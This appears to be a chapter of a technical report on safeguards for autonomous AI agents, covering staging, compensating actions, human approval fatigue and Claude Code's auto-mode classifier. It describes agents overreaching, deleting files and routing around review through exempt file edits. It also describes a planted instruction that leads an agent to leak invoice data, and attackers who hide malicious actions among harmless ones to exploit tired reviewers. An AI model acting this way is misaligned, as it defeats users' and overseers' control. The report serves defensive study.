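Staging avoids some of these problems by keeping the agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that works like this:

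1. The agent's writes, deletions and renames go into a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, but the real ones stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and saves or discards them. The agent can't save its own changes.

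Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS can block access to sensitive files or ask the user before the agent opens them.

The test of YoloFS covered 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of those eight, the agent found it unusual that a command meant to check code had deleted two files. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage. For instance, it considered it normal for a deployment script to delete the source folder. The original files were still safe at that point, but a user would have had to notice the deletion during the final review, and the test didn't include human reviewers. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were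 easier to spot than they would be in a large project.

YoloFS caused little delay or extra work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it. Users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. Reading and writing speeds were within 2% of an ordinary filesystem's. In a larger programming test, saving more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

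The refund agent also needs to stage payments and emails. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a shadow copy and puts outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks all of them together, including which earlier results each action depended on. It then either saves the changes and sends the outbox actions, or discards everything.

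In Anna's case, the five record changes would wait in the shadow copy, and the refund and two emails would wait in the outbox. Comparing the complaint with the order would reveal the mismatch, and Cordon would discard all eight actions.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks such as mass deletions and secrets hidden in outgoing messages. A plain agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the problems that Cordon addresses, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar kinds of harm. Cordon undid local changes in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks. With Cordon, tasks finished about a quarter faster than with the plain agent, excluding time spent waiting for approval.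 This comparison used the same risky workflows, so it is weak evidence about speed in ordinary work.

Staging doesn't work well when the agent needs the real result of an action before it can continue. If the email to Anna must quote the payment service's reference number, the refund has to happen first, unless the harness fills in the number later. A crash while Cordon is emptying the outbox can also leave it unclear whether a payment went through. Each request therefore carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

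### Running a refund chain backwards

Once an action has taken effect outside the shop, the shop can no longer discard it and needs a compensating action. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which uses compensating actions for long database transactions. A database can make a short transaction all or nothing, but doing the same for a long one can hold up other work. A saga splits the transaction into smaller steps, T1, T2, T3 and so on, which take effect separately. Each step has a matching compensating action, C1, C2 or C3. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, then C2, then C1.

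If the shop discovered the confusion between Anna and Anne only after the run had finished, it would work backwards from the last call.

| Original action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send Anne a receipt | Apologise and ask her to delete it | Anne may have read about Anna's complaint |
| Tell Anna that her refund is on its way | Send a correction | Anna has two contradictory emails |
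| Refund Anne | Ask her to return the money | The shop loses the money if she refuses |
| Change five customer and order records | Restore the old values and add a note about the mistake | The history contains the error and its correction |
| Read Anne's records | None | Anne's data is still in the run's history |

The sequence of compensating actions matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the shop restored the records first, the order might look unrefunded, and another run could refund it again. The staff might also lose the payment reference they need to recover the money. Even when every compensating action works, Anna still has a broken kettle, so the shop must start a new refund for her.

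The remedy for leaked data depends on the kind of data. The shop can make a leaked password useless by changing it. If the agent had disclosed Anna's home address, the shop could only warn her and ask the recipient to delete it.

Sagas are harder to write for agents, because an agent chooses its steps during the run, so a programmer can't list every sequence in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that stores each step's inputs, outputs and context, then uses them to reverse a single operation or a whole workflow. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) propose a recovery program that works from a log of the agent's tool calls. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the failure looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. A developer can specify which tool reverses which, or RAC can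 get this from the tool's MCP description or have a model infer it.

Perera and colleagues compared the two systems with a plain agent on simulated customer service tasks.

| Domain | Measure | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Success | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| | Time and tokens | 52 s, 48,000 | 76 s, 80,000 | 50 s, 77,000 |
| Retail | Success | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| | Time and tokens | 28 s, 49,000 | 65 s, 71,000 | 22 s, 66,000 |
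| Telecoms | Success | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| | Time and tokens | 16 s, 49,000 | 32 s, 100,000 | 58 s, 176,000 |

Success here includes handing a request to a person without leaving side effects, so a success doesn't always mean the agent completed the task. Perera and colleagues also had to modify SagaLLM because the published code failed, which makes the comparison less reliable.

In a harder test focused on undo, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, all three systems failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the failures are a good reason to test an undo procedure before relying on it.

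RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it, so it could report a complete rollback after an agent had sent an email. The shop should instead have a person review any completed action that has no known compensation, unless the action only read data.

Undoing actions can also get out of control. In an extra test without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. Compensating actions can also move money and send messages, so the shop should count them towards its caps. It should add refunds and reversals together instead of subtracting one from the other. Otherwise, an agent that kept paying and reclaiming the same $40 would never reach the cap.

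## What human approval catches and misses

When nobody can undo an action, a person's approval may be the last chance to stop it. The shop's $125 threshold for refunds was based on a guess that a reviewer catches 80% of errors. In experiments from 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of harmful requests. The 14% came from a test with one dangerous request per session, and the 76% from a test in which half of the requests were harmful and the screen explained what each would do.

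### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval prompt usually shows the name of a tool or command, sometimes its arguments, and buttons to allow or deny it. The prompt for Anne Lind's refund would not show who sent the complaint, so even an attentive reviewer would probably approve it.

Prompts from coding agents have the same gap. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse, and user review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. A few reports had both problems.

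A request can also look harmless because the harmful step came earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

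Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
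| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The false-negative rate, the share of harmful requests that people approved, fell by more than half. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that they refused, rose from 8.3% to 14.2%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen contained the same facts as the log, but stated the effect of the action in plain words and linked to the evidence. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

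A plain statement also has to be correct, as all of them were in this study. In a separate test, the program that would supply the statements recognised 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. A reviewer who trusted the program would probably approve the seven it missed.

False positives matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the shop's reviewers checked all 100 refunds a day and performed like these volunteers. Replacing the shortest prompt with the most informative one would catch about one extra wrong refund a week, but it would also block about six more correct refunds a day. The shop's reviewers would probably block fewer correct refunds, since the volunteers saw so many harmful requests that they had good reason to be suspicious.

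### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Reviewers who approve nearly every request may well be doing so without checking, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent's 2,000 daily calls, 10 of which are wrong, would approve 99.5% of them. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate would refuse 60 calls, and those could include all 10 wrong ones or none. Someone has to know which calls were wrong to tell how many the reviewer caught.

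The comparison with plans is also ambiguous, because a user may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better, but rarely has a reason to refuse a request to list a folder or run a test. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

The sessions without prompts are clearer evidence that people find the prompts too demanding, because nobody approves individual actions in those sessions. Some of these users may have a good reason, such as working in a sandbox. Others have allowed more than they realise. Anthropic found many standing rules that permit any command starting with `python`, and Python can do nearly anything the user can.

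*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

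Most respondents (77%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This helps only when they can recognise such a request, and a command like `python3 setup.py` doesn't show whether the script will do any of these things.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured directly how often people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs.

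The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The published totals are enough to calculate the overlap between the two.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could a change in who was still working, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts.

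The early figure is more worrying because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Keeping reviewers fresh would not have solved the problem. These testers either didn't read the command, didn't understand it or didn't think it mattered.

The last possibility is a serious weakness of the experiment. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone who knows that an environment is artificial may reasonably care less about a deletion. A developer guarding a real production database would probably do better. The large sample limits the sampling error to about two percentage points but doesn't correct for the artificial setting.

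Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether a few testers would reliably catch such commands or many would catch them occasionally by luck. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands in this test, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The company chose which commands counted as dangerous, and its classifier is designed to block such commands. These problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%, but an independent test is needed to confirm the exact figures. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

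A catch rate of 13.6% would raise the shop's threshold at which asking for approval is worthwhile from $125 to about $735, and a rate of 5% would raise it to $2,000. A refund reviewer who knows the shop's orders should do better than a tester in an unfamiliar project, but the shop shouldn't assume an 80% catch rate without measuring it.

### How reviewers get used to prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests pile up. Researchers saw similar behaviour long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate. The results of a large 2013 study of browser warnings were more encouraging, because a warning's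 effect depended strongly on its design.

Some of this decline is habituation, meaning people respond less to something they have seen many times. A break may help a tired reviewer recover, but a reviewer who has learned that prompts are almost always harmless will probably approve the first one on Monday morning as quickly as before.

The problem may get worse as agents improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case that needs a person. If the refund agent handled every routine complaint, its reviewers would gradually lose the experience that helps them spot an unusual one. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and doesn't test it on people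 who review agents' work.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how with a simple formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the number they can handle before they tire. Up to C, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

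Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, having labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of any action that simple rules couldn't settle. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the others went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired.

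| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review does worse because the reviewer uses up attention on harmless actions before some of the dangerous ones arrive. But sending fewer helps only if those left out are less dangerous than average. If every action were equally likely to be harmful, each extra review would still increase the expected number of harmful actions caught under this formula, since the chance of catching one never falls below 20%.

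In the earlier example of clustered errors, the refund agent's 10 unusual cases account for 80% of the expected errors in the day's 100 runs. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw only those 10 refunds would catch every wrong one. The same reviewer would catch only about 56% of the day's wrong refunds if all 100 arrived in random order.

An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, after which the success rate began to rise. Someone could try this on the shop by filing dozens of trivial complaints before a false one.

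These results come from a simulation in which Turan chose the slope and the floor instead of measuring them in people. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at the start.

Even reviewers who never tire may disagree about what to stop. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one considered 45 safe. These reviewers were also simulated, so human agreement could be higher or lower.

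### Why rules set in advance protected less

Michael and Roesner's survey of permission systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), finds that commercial agents mostly make users choose between constant permission requests and AI guardrails that they can't always control. User-written rules seem to offer an alternative, because one rule can settle many later requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass.

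The first of three groups approved or refused each action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach stopped |
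|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap to automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

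Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. Across the 35 people in this group, the 245 overreach actions had the following outcomes.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. But choosing "ask" doesn't by itself explain the weaker protection, since the people who judged every action also had to decide on all seven overreach actions. They approved 40% of them, while the people with rules approved 67% of those they were asked about. If the people with rules had also approved 40%, the rules would have stopped about 61% of overreach, about as much as judging every action did.

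Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or assumed that a request was acceptable because it had passed a rule. People who would have refused certain actions may also have chosen "never" for them, so that those the assistant did ask were more willing to approve. But that can't be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead among people with rules even when the automatic blocks are counted.

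The automated review had a different weakness: it relied on users to reject the actions it referred to them. Its model correctly referred all seven overreach actions, but people approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since users can welcome an action they didn't request. For example, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Other approvals are harder to defend. People with rules were prompted about 56 overreach actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take by itself, and they approved 24 of them.

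The day was simulated, took a few minutes and involved no real money or private messages. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, although the result was similar among earlier recruits. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

Yan's participants had to set rules without knowing what the assistant would attempt. Only 10 of 35 chose a "never" rule for private data, although it would have stopped all of that overreach without blocking any necessary action. The shop has an advantage because it knows what its agent has to do. It can safely forbid access to supplier contracts, for example, because no refund requires them.

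### Which remedies are likely to help

Reducing prompts is necessary, but the evidence doesn't suggest it is enough. In Yan's experiment, the two groups with fewer prompts stopped less overreach, though 18 decisions are too few to show much about fatigue. Turan's model suggests removing the prompts least likely to matter. For the refund agent, these are routine refunds where the name, email address and order all match.

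Stating an action's effect in plain words has better support, though Hossain and colleagues' test was small and Yan's participants approved many plainly described actions. A useful prompt for the mix-up would be "Anna Lind sent this complaint. This refund would pay Anne Lind." The harness, not the agent, should build this prompt from the mailbox and the order record, because the agent has treated the two people as one.

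Varying a prompt's appearance might also slow habituation, since people readily accept dialogs that look familiar. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested this. Random colour changes would probably become routine too, so the appearance should depend on the risk. If the prompt for a refund with mismatched names looks different from the prompt for an ordinary refund, the reviewer has a reason to stop.

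Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. A refund reviewer could read the complaint and find the order independently, and the harness could then compare the reviewer's decision with the agent's. This would catch the confusion between Anna and Anne even if the reviewer never suspected the agent. It takes longer than clicking a button, so it makes more sense for large refunds than for all of them.

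A second reviewer helps if the two people miss different things. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. If each caught only 13.6%, they would together catch about 25%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they see the same prompt with the same facts missing, and each may count on the other to be careful. Anthropic's experiment gives a small warning that a person and an automated check can also miss the same things. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The second reviewer should therefore have different information, such as the payment history instead of the agent's summary.

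Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that test whether reviewers are paying attention. Planted errors are especially useful to the shop because real ones are rare. At one wrong refund every two days, the shop would need about 40 days to see 20, and it might never learn about those its reviewers approved. Twenty planted refunds over a few weeks would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 40%. The harness must discard a planted refund if someone approves it. Staff should also know about the tests and what the shop will do with the results, because Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

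### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under European law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

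The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives two starting dates. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers products subject to other EU safety laws. Both dates are the result of a postponement, as the Slovenian regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but a similar agent that decided on credit could be covered.

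It is still unclear how regulators will judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that its reviewers know about automation bias. But Anthropic's testers could refuse every dangerous command and still approved 86% of them, so a provider that wants to demonstrate effective oversight should also measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

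## What automated review catches and misses

Claude Code has a setting called auto mode, in which a language model replaces the person who approves tool calls. This is the automated check that outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It is a good example of how automated review works and where it fails because Anthropic has described its design in detail and outside researchers have tested it.

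### One command's path through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's own incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, that command would take this path:

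1. Claude Code checks its permission rules. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and users can add rules of their own. Auto mode sets aside any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. No remaining rule covers the deletion.
2. Claude Code lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect those changes through version control. The deletion is a shell command, so this exemption doesn't apply.
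3. A fast filter reads the command. The filter is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's description) that answers only whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs.
4. If the filter answers yes, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step. It compares the command with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the model blocks the command.
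5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might ask the user which branches to delete.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to a person. If it is running in a mode where nobody can answer, it ends the process.

If the agent can continue after a block, a false alarm wastes one attempt instead of ending the whole run. But a persistent agent also gets more chances to get a harmful action through. Auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions in one of Anthropic's tests. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a model that has blocked one version of a command will probably block a similar one, but still above 17% for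 an agent that keeps trying.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier, Anthropic's name for the model that reviews the agent's tool calls, receives only those calls and the user's messages. Claude Code removes the agent's other text, because a statement that a deletion is safe might lead the classifier to approve it. It also removes the results of tool calls, where attackers can plant instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.

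Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

With this design, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never mentioned, it may have looked the number up or invented it.

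This would be a serious gap for the refund agent. It reads customers' emails through a tool, so a classifier of this kind would see neither Anna Lind's complaint nor the search that returned two similar names, and would have to judge a refund to Anne almost without context. The shop could pass each complaint to the agent as a user message instead, but then the classifier might treat a customer's demand as authorisation. When Sharma and colleagues checked their own test of auto mode, they placed the instruction to make a call in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is reasonable when the user is a developer giving the agent orders, but not when the user is a customer who wants money.

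Handoffs create a similar problem. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it asks for looks authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with what the user said, and it can refuse the handoff. The subagent's own calls go through the same review as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads its full history of actions in case something it read had hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem then, it only attaches a warning to the results, which can protect the main agent from a false result but comes too late to stop the subagent's actions.

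### How often auto mode was wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. It measured them on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
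| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some harmful actions that the filter had flagged. It can't offset these misses by catching harmful actions that the filter allowed, because it receives only the calls that the filter flagged.

Long runs would be impractical without the second stage. At the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would use up a session's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed calls. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4%, and reaching the limit would take about 5,000 calls.

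As a rough illustration, suppose the same rates applied to the shop's refund agent and its reads skipped review. Of the remaining 800 calls a day, four would be wrong. The filter alone would block about 68 harmless calls a day, while both stages together would block only about three. However, using both stages would let through one more wrong call every two or three days than the filter alone. The shop might accept the extra errors for changes to its records but not for large refunds.

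The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% false-positive rate. It corresponds to nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 calls, so its interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of 52 cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The difference between the two stages is only five or six actions.

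The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may also be harder for a model to notice, and a larger sample collected the same way wouldn't resolve this doubt.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history, yet the classifier accepted such remarks as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found that every change did more harm than good. It concedes that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who reads every request carefully.

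### When the request itself is ambiguous

Auto mode did much worse on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and delete stored files in simulated systems. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also contained similarly named jobs that the agent had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised, and an action counted as unsafe if it touched any other target.

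The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. These are the results for the actions the classifier reviewed and for the file edits that auto mode exempts from review.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

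Ji and colleagues point out that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases were accidents in ordinary work, while AmPermBench is designed to place permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The two tests also define harm differently. In AmPermBench, cancelling one wrong test job counts as much as restarting the wrong production service. A mistake as small as cancelling a test job might never have entered Anthropic's set, because an employee would have had to object to it.

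The exempt edits explain only a small part of the gap. Without them, the false-negative rate falls from 81% to 70%, which is still 53 points above Anthropic's figure. Most of the difference must therefore come from the harder requests and the stricter definition of harm.

The exemption is still a weakness. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allowed the edit. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade review, much as the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports used shell commands when a file tool refused. In the simulation, editing the list had the same effect as deleting the files. That is less common in real projects, so the test may exaggerate the problem, but many companies keep files that control live systems in a project folder. The exemption was still in place in version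 2.1.288, according to the test set-up in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

Auto mode was somewhat better at stopping bulk actions than precise ones. It allowed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range, though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. A command to delete one colleague's branch looks routine, as would a refund for Anne's order. When the stakes were higher, the classifier blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe. On production systems, it missed 75% of unsafe actions, compared with 88% at lower stakes, but it blocked 35% of safe ones, compared with 9%.

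Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests without permission checks. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without checks and 42 with auto mode. Each request was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. The test covered one model and the April 2026 version of auto mode. Another model, Claude Opus, judged which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

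### Later changes and retests

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository. Before code leaves the computer, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. This information comes from the software instead of the agent, so it fills some gaps without giving the agent a chance to persuade the classifier. Anthropic also added "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

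Some of these changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7%.

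That figure mixes new attacks with ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so it may overstate the improvement against new attacks. On the new attacks alone, which are better evidence, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its false-negative rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless calls. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were artificial and malicious, while the 52 earlier cases were honest overreach.

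Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off. In August 2026, an outside researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where automated review was associated with a fall in the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

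Tests of this kind don't show how much harm occurs in ordinary use, so Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

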